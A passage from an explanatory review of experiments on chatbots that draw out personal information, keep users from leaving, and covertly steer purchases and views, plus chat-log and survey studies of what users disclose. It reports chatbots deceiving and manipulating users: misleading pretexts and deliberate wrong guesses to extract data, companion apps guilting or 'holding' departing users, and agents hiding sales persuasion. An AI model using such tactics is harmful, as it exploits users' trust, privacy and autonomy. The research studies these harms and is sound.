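Zhan and colleagues also compared their chatbots with a form, on which another 50 people could provide personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 12 of them (24%) provided any, and the three who filled in every field all gave false information. By contrast, with the largest model, 97.5% of the people who talked to the benefit-based chatbot disclosed something, as did 93% of those who talked to the reciprocal chatbot.

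This gap is large, but the comparison favours the chatbots. The researchers chose the two most successful of their nine chatbots designed to elicit personal information, and they recruited the form group separately. The form said that every answer was optional and had a button for continuing without giving any data, so refusing took one click. In the chat, users had to ignore or decline each question as it came. The paper also compares the share of the chatbots' personal questions that people answered (84% to 88%) with the share of form users who filled in every field (6%). These figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of questions and the second is a share of people.

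The difference in how easy it was to refuse may explain much of the gap, and forms and conversations also differ this way in practice. The reciprocal chatbot also drew more personal answers. The form's open question produced, at most, remarks such as "I like country music". One participant who asked the chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up telling it that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage.

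The best-known number from this research is less reliable. The press release states that malicious chatbots can lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information, but it doesn't explain the calculation. The figure doesn't appear in the paper, in the slides that Zhan and colleagues presented at the conference, or in HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary by the researchers' own group. It may be a ratio of two averages for particular chatbots. If so, it could exaggerate a modest difference, because most people told the benign chatbot almost nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce a very large multiple. Writers should stop using the figure unless someone publishes how it was calculated.

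### Aiming for one particular fact

The chatbots in that study accepted any personal information they could get. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, a separate team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also tested whether a chatbot could obtain a chosen kind, such as financial or medical information, while helping with something else. They studied four strategies:

- moving gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one;
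- making a wrong guess about the user, who then corrects it;
- mentioning what other people do or share;
- giving a misleading reason for needing the information.

Two further versions of the chatbot mixed these strategies. One picked among them at random, and the other chose based on how willing and able to disclose the user seemed. The comparison chatbot used none of the four strategies, but the researchers gave it the same hidden goal of obtaining personal information and designed it to avoid looking intrusive.

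In November 2024, 84 participants, mostly Chinese university students, each held nine conversations with a chatbot about study, work or everyday life. The nine conversations took about 50 minutes in total. Half of the chatbot versions sought a particular kind of personal information, and the other half sought any personal information. Each half had seven versions, so an even split would put only six people in each group.

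Chatbots using the strategies obtained at least one item of the chosen kind of information in 61.7% of conversations, compared with 20.2% for a comparison chatbot that was also trying to extract information. The strategies therefore roughly tripled the success rate, which is the headline increase of 205.4%. The experiment included no benign chatbot, so the figure does not measure how much more people disclosed than they would have to an ordinary assistant.

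The paper gives a second success rate for the comparison chatbot, 32.7%, without explaining the difference. Relative to that rate, the gains range from 41.3% for the wrong guess to 124.2% for the version that adapted to the user, which succeeded in 73.3% of conversations. Adaptation probably helped, but the groups were small and there are two baselines, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

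Making a wrong guess to invite correction succeeded in 46.2% of conversations, a higher rate than the comparison chatbot's but lower than any other strategy's. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the technique works, but not that it is unusually powerful.

When the chatbot sought any kind of personal information, users mostly told it about their habits, studies and work, and never gave it authenticating information, which identifies a person or gives access to an account. When it specifically sought authenticating information, it obtained it in 43.7% of conversations. One student who was struggling to revise gave a phone number after the chatbot offered to set up reminders. Another user refused to provide a work login because company policy forbade it. This refusal is more encouraging than most of the study's findings, because it shows a user turning down a plausible request by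 following a firm rule learned beforehand.

The researchers report that people found the manipulative chatbots more empathetic and trustworthy, but their results only partly support this. When the chatbot sought any personal information, people trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the comparison chatbot and were more satisfied with it. When it sought a particular kind, the result for trust was weaker, with no significant drop. The questionnaires covered trust, usability, effort and negative attitudes but had no separate scale for empathy, so the evidence for empathy comes from comments in which people called the chatbots warm, patient or polite. One participant found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic, and another thought it asked personal questions to help with the task.

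Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the technique works equally well with large and small models, because they found no significant difference among GPT-4o and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. However, GPT-4o wrote all the replies users saw. The other models only assessed the user and planned what to do next, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a small model could conduct the whole conversation as persuasively. The researchers also didn't check whether people's answers were true, although participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. This is a serious gap, because false answers were common with some of the chatbots in the King's College study.

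### A longer trial without hostile instructions

The main experiment of 2026, *Tailored to you*, used chatbots that were not designed to extract personal information. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and analysed the 992 people who completed the study. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another's received a summary of them, and a third's received a profile based on a survey the user had filled in. The researchers registered their main questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

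Personalisation did not affect how much people said they had disclosed, how close they felt to the chatbot, or how much they regretted sharing information. This null result is important because it suggests that memory does not automatically make a companion better at drawing out secrets.

In the conversations themselves, the researchers counted an average of 3.34 disclosures with the chatbot that had memory and 3.04 with the one that didn't. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The count also rose faster from day to day in the memory group. However, this analysis was exploratory, so the effect would need to be confirmed in another experiment. If it is real, people disclosed slightly more to the chatbot with memory and didn't notice.

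A clearer result is that disclosure rose over the five days in every group, by about 0.16 items per session for the chatbot without memory. Feelings of closeness also rose, and by the end people considered it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI. Familiarity alone may lead people to disclose more. However, the study can't show that closeness caused the disclosures, and the daily topics the researchers assigned may have influenced what people shared.

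The researchers also changed the chatbots' instructions before the main trial to prevent the model from escalating the emotional content of conversations, as it had in some conversations during a two-day pilot. A commercial companion might not have that restraint. The null results therefore apply to memory in a chatbot that gives advice and avoids amplifying emotions, not to memory combined with persistent personal questions.

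### When disclosure helps the user

These experiments mainly measure what chatbots get people to disclose, but disclosing may also benefit people. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* cites randomised trials in which chatbots that followed fixed rules reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, and a meta-analysis that found moderate to large effects on psychological distress and depression. Chatbots that generate their own text did notably well.

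People who use such a chatbot almost always tell it how they feel, so these results are evidence against treating every intimate disclosure as a harm. But they don't show that disclosure itself helped. A trial of a mental health chatbot tests everything it offers, which may include advice and exercises, and any of these could cause an improvement. To show that confiding helps, a study would have to compare people who confide with similar people who use the same chatbot without confiding.

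The benefits of everyday advice are less clear. *Tailored to you* cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI after 20-minute conversations, but that the advice does not improve their well-being.

A chatbot's usefulness can also lead people to disclose more. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, most of whom did not think a chatbot could care about them or share their feelings. They still said that its detailed understanding and its help had led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. The researchers recruited only people who had experienced empathy from a chatbot and relied on their memories, so the interviews can't establish cause. But the findings are consistent with the comments about the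 reciprocal chatbot, whose users liked its relevant questions. If usefulness does encourage disclosure, making a chatbot seem less human would remove only part of its influence.

It also makes the benefits harder to weigh against the risks. A user may feel better after describing a panic attack but be worse off if the description later influences which advertisements she sees. Nothing in the trials suggests that the relief depends on a company storing what she said, so evidence that confiding helps is a poor argument for keeping or reusing what people confide.

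### From paid participants to real companions

The participants in these experiments differ from companion users in ways that could have made them disclose either more or less. Zhan and colleagues recruited people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98% or more. Such people are used to giving their age and country in surveys, and these were among the facts they disclosed most often. They may also have trusted the chatbot because it was part of a university study. But they took part for $4, and someone who opens a companion app after a breakup has far stronger reasons to talk. Random assignment makes the comparisons between chatbots fair, but we can't infer from them how much a lonely person would tell the same chatbot.

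Single-session experiments probably understate how much being liked helps a chatbot collect personal information. Participants annoyed by a direct chatbot can still answer its questions for 20 minutes because they agreed to finish the task, whereas in ordinary use they would close the app. The reciprocal chatbot collected less in one conversation, but it might collect more than the direct one over time if its users kept coming back. This is speculation, since none of these experiments spent weeks following a chatbot designed to elicit personal information. Participants in the Tsinghua experiment held nine conversations, but in a single session that averaged less than an hour.

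The models were also old or small by current standards. A newer one should be better at remembering details and asking relevant questions, which users of the reciprocal chatbot particularly liked. But it might also be less likely to follow instructions to collect personal data, and users who have grown used to chatbots might be more guarded. The results from 2024 and 2025 therefore don't show whether newer models would get people to disclose more.

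The researchers' count of disclosures gives a hobby the same weight as a health condition, even though a chatbot that learned of one person's pregnancy could do more harm than one that collected ten people's favourite films. Longer conversations also offer more opportunities to disclose, which can raise the count.

Most importantly, researchers had given the eliciting chatbots hostile instructions to seek personal information. This closely resembles the threat Zhan and colleagues had in mind, in which a fraudster builds a custom chatbot and offers it to the public. They note that OpenAI's store alone contained more than three million custom chatbots, and that their own took little technical skill to make. The experiments are good evidence that a fraudster's chatbot could get people to disclose personal information, but they are not evidence that Replika, Character.AI or any other company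 gives its companions similar instructions.

A company might still get some of the same behaviour just by training a companion to keep people talking. To find out how much the warmth matters, researchers would need an affectionate companion and a neutral one that asked the same questions equally often, and participants who had chosen to use a companion for their own reasons. They would have to follow the participants for months and check at least some of their answers. An ethics board would probably not let a university draw secrets out of lonely people for that long without telling them. A company could run much the same comparison as a routine product test and would not have to publish the result.

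## Experiments on prolonging conversations and steering decisions

A company can learn more about its users by having its chatbot ask more questions or keep them talking longer. Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave in their 2025 working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that they focused on goodbyes because a goodbye shows very clearly that the user wants to go.

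In records from companion apps, users said goodbye in about 11% to 23% of conversations, and they were more likely to do so after longer ones. Apps therefore usually get no warning that a user is about to leave, but the users who do say goodbye are probably the more involved ones.

### The audit of six apps

To see how apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers used a simulated user, a language model that plays a person. It held 200 conversations with each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. Each time it started afresh, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although only the apps and their replies were real.

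Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The most common, at 34% of manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if the user left (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described the companion physically holding the user back (13%). In 3%, the companion carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

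The apps differed greatly. PolyBuzz's companions used at least one tactic in 59% of their replies and Talkie's in 57%, compared with 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app for mental health and well-being, never used any.

Accounts of the audit give different overall rates. The revised paper, the source of these app-by-app rates, reports 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31%. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports "over one-third" and Karpas nearly 40%, both consistent with the revised figure. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%. Judging only from the counts, that version may have left out Chai as well as Flourish, which would give 347 of 800 replies, or 43.4%. The 37.4% figure is the better one to quote because anyone can check it against the counts.

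The audit is good evidence that several popular apps produce such messages by default, because the messages appeared after only four exchanges with the simulated user. The overall rate is harder to interpret because it counts "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say, the same as a companion grabbing the user's arm. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also chose popular characters at random, so the results may partly reflect the kinds of character those apps' users like.

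The audit also cannot show how the messages arose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for them, training for engagement produced them, or they emerged some other way. Flourish shows that a companion can let users end a conversation, but a well-being app may differ from the others in many ways besides how it handles goodbyes.

### What happened after the goodbye

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those in the audit. Participants could end the conversation with a button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

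In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read an exchange from an invented app with one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent, on average | Extra time | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
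| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| It says they were only just getting to know each other | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| It says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after the goodbye rose up to 14-fold. That figure is for the number of messages sent after the "one more thing" reply, which went from an average of about one for every four people to between three and four per person. The near-zero baseline inflates the multiple, and a similar baseline may have inflated the "12.5 times" figure for disclosure.

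The neutral farewell also gave people nothing to answer, whereas almost anyone who hears "I want to say one more thing" will ask what it is. An innocent question, such as whether Jessie should remember the chat, might also have kept people for another message or two. The experiment didn't test such a question, so it can't separate the effect of emotional manipulation from people's habit of replying when somebody leaves a conversation unfinished.

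Afterwards, people rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, which suggests that angry people stayed just long enough to object.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people replied politely and 15% reacted negatively, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?" Politeness may therefore matter as much as the two emotions the researchers emphasise.

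A further experiment, with 1,160 people, supports this. It tested the "one more thing" message again, after either five or 15 minutes of chat, and the message worked equally well after both. Curiosity again played a part, but it accounted for only about six or seven seconds of extra time and a quarter to a third of a message. It accounted for no reliable increase in words, so most of the effect must have come from something else.

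The final experiment shows how these messages might hurt a company. Begging and grabbing made people much more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message had no significant effect on any of these. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they may have noticed it and not minded much. The HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. If people behave as they say they would, a company that ran these tests on its own users would find that its most effective message was also one of the least damaging to the company.

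### Longer conversations and disclosure

De Freitas and colleagues counted seconds, messages and words but not personal facts, so their experiments can't show that keeping people talking when they try to leave makes them disclose more. The most effective message gained an average of 15 extra words, and many people would have used them to ask what Jessie wanted to say. After a companion grabbed one participant, the participant put it off by suggesting "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST", which reveals a time zone and something about the person's evening, but these details are much less sensitive than a medical history.

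Longer conversations still give users an opportunity to disclose personal information. A few extra minutes every night for a year could yield a good deal of it, particularly if the user has just been talking about something painful, but those minutes could equally consist of repeated goodnights. Researchers would have to count what people disclosed after saying goodbye and compare it with what they disclosed to a chatbot that let them leave, accounting for anything they would otherwise have disclosed the next day.

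### Agents with a hidden goal

Keeping users in a conversation is worth more to a company if the chatbot can also influence what they do next. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this kind of influence on 233 people, using three versions of GPT-4o. Each participant received either three shopping problems or three emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one over budget and one with a low initial price but ongoing fees. The harmful ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

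People rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral chatbot tried to help. The manipulative one had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option. It would score 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one and none if they chose the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt.

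With the manipulative chatbot, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of shopping cases, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. The rates for emotional problems were 42.3% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for shopping, a somewhat smaller difference.

The list of tactics did not increase these rates. The chatbot that had it reached 59.6% for shopping and 41.5% for emotional problems, although it relied heavily on making people feel good. Shoppers were also more suspicious of it, with 28.9% mentioning signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative chatbot. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to influence people. That goes slightly too far, because the simpler chatbot also had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities before replying. The experiment shows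 that a list of named tactics added little influence when the chatbot already had this information and these instructions.

These choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, unbranded products, and problems that belonged to an imaginary user. Participants therefore had less reason to resist bad advice than someone spending their own savings. But the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might be easier to manipulate.

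### Sponsored recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave people a more realistic choice. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The system secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better suited to the reader than the others.

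Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chat agent running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The final column shows how accurately people could name the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in naming them |
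|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat agent, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat agent with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat agent with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a conversation made no significant difference. The large increase came when the researchers told the agent to sell. A company that adds a chat agent to its shop is therefore not necessarily manipulating its customers. The agent's instructions, which customers can't see, matter much more.

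The agents praised sponsored books lavishly, but praise was so common that it did not predict who would choose one. Readers chose sponsored books more often when the agent attached caveats to the alternatives, described the alternatives flatly, or tied the sponsored books to what the reader had said about their tastes. The agents chose when to use these techniques, so the experiment can't prove that any of them caused the result. The last technique connects steering with disclosure, since a preference that someone mentions to get better advice can become part of a sales pitch.

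Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The covert agent had to tone down its caveats and personal appeals, and a third fewer people chose sponsored books with it than with the openly enthusiastic agent. But nearly twice as many people chose sponsored books with the covert agent as with the search page, and few could identify what it had promoted.

The harm to participants is less clear. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by about one in the search group. This drop comes closest to directly measuring a dark pattern, because it reflects choices that people reversed once they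 were informed. It probably misses some people, because they could switch only to a dollar and not to the book they would otherwise have picked. The stakes were also low, since people would regret being steered to the wrong popular novel less than being steered to the wrong loan.

The "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose sponsored books, even with a warning beforehand. Salvi and colleagues suspect the labels failed because a shopper who sees one learns something about the book but may still take the agent's criticism of the other books as honest advice. In contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence in political conversations. One version of that disclosure was a card, shown before the chat, containing the chatbot's actual instructions. However, people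 may be more wary of a political argument than of a book recommendation, so the wording of the disclosures may not fully explain the different results.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Results from a single session may not carry over to everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

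The covert chatbot had very little effect. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, its eight weeks of argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On the broader measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect, 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034 (a standard deviation describes how widely people's answers vary).

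This is the best evidence against the fear that a chatbot can gradually talk its users into anything, and a reason to expect less from covert steering in general. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the political danger because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Their covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention an economic policy, which many people seldom do. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

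In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show that open persuasion can be strong but fades quickly. They compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 online conversations. On British political issues, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, including world champions who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

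The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Anyone trying to change a person's long-term views would therefore have to keep talking to them. Selling is easier because a purchase only takes a moment, and the buyer may change their mind too late for a refund.

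Shopping also avoids the main obstacle that the covert political chatbot faced. Someone who asks a chat agent which book to buy has already raised the subject and wants an opinion, often without having a firm one of their own. So the eight-week result does not contradict the experiment with sponsored books. A companion's ability to steer decisions probably depends on whether it waits for the user to raise the subject. If it mentioned a paid upgrade only when the user brought up money, it would have few chances to sell it, but it can also steer the conversation there itself.

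### What rapport adds

None of this yet shows that friendliness itself makes people easier to steer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human debaters came mainly from the amount of information it could provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, its advantage disappeared. The accuracy of the claims seemed to matter less than their number.

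Warmth did not make the human persuaders much more persuasive either. Most said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and they were no more persuasive than those who relied on information. Personal attention may also persuade less than people expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a political message to the reader, or letting the reader discuss it with an AI, was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

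Seeming human could even be a disadvantage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with people about everyday questions, such as the best time of day to exercise. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. A companion with opinions and feelings of its own might meet more of the resistance people show each other. Nobody in these experiments had a relationship with the chatbot, though, and people who do may not want to argue with it at all.

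Rapport may still matter despite this evidence. People in the fundraising experiment rated AI as both more empathetic and more informative than the fundraisers, so either quality could have helped. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers, and cite research in which messages between friends were unusually effective. Salvi and colleagues suggest that repeated shopping sessions could build trust and strengthen an agent's influence, or could make users more sceptical.

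None of these experiments varied how attached people were to a chatbot and then measured a decision. The closest is De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of five and 15 minutes of chat, but ten extra minutes with Jessie, an unfamiliar chatbot, creates little attachment. The researchers had expected guilt to play little part, since people usually feel guilty towards those they are close to. According to Harvard Gazette, De Freitas had previously found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions. A plea not to leave might work much better on those users than on the people who chatted with Jessie, or they might have heard it so often that they ignore it.

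A long study comparing warm and neutral companions, which disclosure research also needs, could test this if both companions recommended the same product in the same words and equally often. Otherwise, attached users might buy more simply because they are likely to spend more time with a companion and so hear more sales pitches.

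## What users tell chatbots, and what they think happens to it

The people in those experiments were paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot. Chat logs show what people tell a chatbot they already use for their own purposes. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained such logs through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The 300 ChatGPT users they recruited through Prolific requested their chat histories from OpenAI and donated them for $5.

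Every participant had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France, and most were under 35. Their histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The participants wrote most of these messages before they knew researchers would read them. But the logs may overstate what most users disclose, because people willing to hand over years of chats are probably less private than average. They may also understate it, because participants could have deleted embarrassing conversations first.

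Earlier collections had bigger problems. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension, and few people would share the ones they were ashamed of. WildChat came from a chatbot service whose users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. It has 4.7 million conversations, but about 95% of its users had only one, so researchers can learn little from it about whether people confide more as they get used to a chatbot.

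### How often personal information appears

Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label every user message for personal data as the GDPR defines it, which covers anything from a name to a diagnosis. GPT-4o found personal data in 22% of turns and 35% of conversations. Its labels matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 262 turns. The 21% error rate is about as large as the share of turns found to contain personal data, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. Comparisons between kinds of conversation are more reliable, provided the model makes mistakes equally often in each.

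The most common types of personal data were locations, family and friends, health, business projects, and personal views and feelings. The paper reports that each appears in 11% to 13% of turns, which is unlikely, because the five figures add up to almost 60% and only 22% of turns contain any personal data. One message can contain several types, but the figures are more likely to be shares of the disclosures than of all turns, and their order is still informative.

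GPT-4o also labelled the role that the user gave ChatGPT in each turn. Users disclosed something personal in more than 35% of the turns in which they treated it as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% of those in which they treated it as an advisor or assistant. Some of the disclosures to a companion may be fictional, because role-play was the most common topic in those turns. A user playing a detective, for example, may state the detective's age and home town.

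However, companion turns made up only 14% of the total. If the percentages are roughly right, about three-quarters of the turns with personal data came from people using ChatGPT as an advisor or assistant. Just over half of the conversations about health and mental health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails. Someone who wants help with a CV has to say where they have worked. Much of what people disclose to ChatGPT therefore seems to be information required for the task, like the manager's name that Ruth gave in the invented dialogue.

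The share of participants who disclosed something personal also grew over time, from between 60% and 70% early in the period to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. After the release, the typical user disclosed a wider variety of facts. The share of participants who sometimes treated ChatGPT as a companion rose from about 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Karnam and colleagues suggest that users may have come to trust the system more. But participants were also bringing it a wider range of topics, and someone who asks about cooking, health and rent has more occasions to mention herself than someone who asks only about code. The disclosure figures aren't rates per message, so they don't show that people became more forthcoming in any given conversation.

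### Elicited or volunteered

The researchers gave GPT-4o only the users' messages to search for personal data. Without the chatbot's messages, "I'm 41" looks the same whether the user volunteered it, answered a direct question or corrected a wrong guess. The 22% therefore measures disclosure but not whether the chatbot elicited it.

Users disclosed personal data in 26% of the turns in which ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, for example by expressing sympathy or calling itself "I", and in 20% of the others. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour elicited the disclosures. In these data a turn starts with the user's message and ends with the reply, so if the researchers made the comparison within turns, as they appear to have done, the human-like behaviour came after the disclosure. ChatGPT may have been responding to what users disclosed, for example by offering condolences to someone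 who mentioned a bereavement.

Karnam and colleagues also studied steering, which they define as ending a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. ChatGPT did this in about 43% of turns, and users went along with it a little less than half the time. The share of conversations in which users went along at least once rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. About 60% of these conversations contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those in which the user ignored all of ChatGPT's steering. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a user who supplies the information ChatGPT asked for counts as having gone along. Longer conversations also give users more chances both to go along and to disclose personal data.

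To separate what users volunteer from what chatbots ask for, researchers would have to code whether the chatbot's message before each disclosure asked for that fact, asked about something else, told a story about itself, promised confidentiality, guessed wrongly or did none of these. They would also have to note whether the user's request needed the fact. They could start simply by counting the disclosures in users' opening messages, since nothing in the conversation can have prompted those. Karnam and colleagues have already labelled the follow-up questions, so they have much of the material needed for this work.

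Without a baseline chatbot for comparison, this coding would not prove that ChatGPT elicits disclosures, but it could count against some theories of why people disclose. For example, if users made most of their disclosures before ChatGPT had asked them anything, its questions could not be the main reason they confide in it.

### The rules users make for themselves

Logs also leave out whatever people decided not to say. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 companion users, most of them on Replika, who had made rules about what to withhold, mostly to protect their identity. Several never shared photos, and others withheld their full names or social security numbers. Four used false names, and one signed up with a separate email address. One considered any text safe to share because nobody could trace it back, but thought the company could identify a face.

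These rules would help if a stranger got hold of a conversation. They do less to keep secrets from the provider, which may have the user's payment details and months of messages about her job, her town and her sister's wedding. The rules also allowed people to discuss their health, money and families.

Even careful users sometimes broke their own rules. One said that a friendly companion made it easy to overshare by mistake, and several had told theirs more than they intended because it remembered earlier conversations and gave emotional replies. Another user was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity. Karnam and colleagues similarly found more disclosure in companion-like turns.

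Many of the interviewees trusted their companion more than the company behind it. One said they worried more about the company than the technology. Others expected the company to use their data wisely, or thought the data was too unimportant to matter. One was happy for the companion to share their conversations with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as if the companion, rather than the company, decided who saw them.

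Several users worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much, because the companion's memory of them depended on those conversations. A user with this worry has a strong reason not to delete them, even if she would like the company to know less about her. On a shopping site, a user loses almost nothing by deleting an old account.

### What users believe about training and deletion

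Many users misunderstand what the privacy settings do. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month, and did not mention privacy when recruiting them. Only 7% had opted out of having their conversations used to train models. Many believed a model could later unlearn information they had given it. A company can delete a conversation from its database and leave it out of future training, but a model that has already trained on it may retain traces. Removing these reliably would mean retraining the model from scratch, which no company could afford to do for each request.

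A much larger survey of 3,270 UK adults supports this. Grosse and Ebert (2025) found that many did not know how companies used their data or that they could opt out.

Americans seem no better informed. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States, recruited through social media and personal contacts. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents averaged 2.4 on whether they read privacy policies and 2.3 on whether they felt well informed. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The British figure of 7% suggests far fewer would actually do it, although the two surveys asked different questions in different countries.

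*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people, mainly in Europe and South Africa, about their past behaviour. Of these, 138 used only online services such as ChatGPT. Another 122 used both online services and a model on their own computer, where no company receives the conversation. The table gives the share of each group who said they had never told an online service about a given subject.

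| Subject | Online services only | Also run a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Account credentials | 92% | 83% |
| Sex and dating | 68% | 40% |
| Religion | 62% | 30% |
| Wealth | 62% | 36% |
| Mental health | 54% | 20% |
| Family and relationships | 51% | 25% |
| Physical health | 39% | 18% |

Half of the people in the second group gave privacy as a reason for running their own model, yet they told online services more about every subject in the table. They also used those services more often and for more purposes. For example, 40% used them for emotional support, compared with 12% of the first group. The researchers warn that people who answered "never" were not necessarily unwilling to share the information. Most people said they would not be worried at all if a chatbot company knew their religion, and many had probably never had a reason to mention it.

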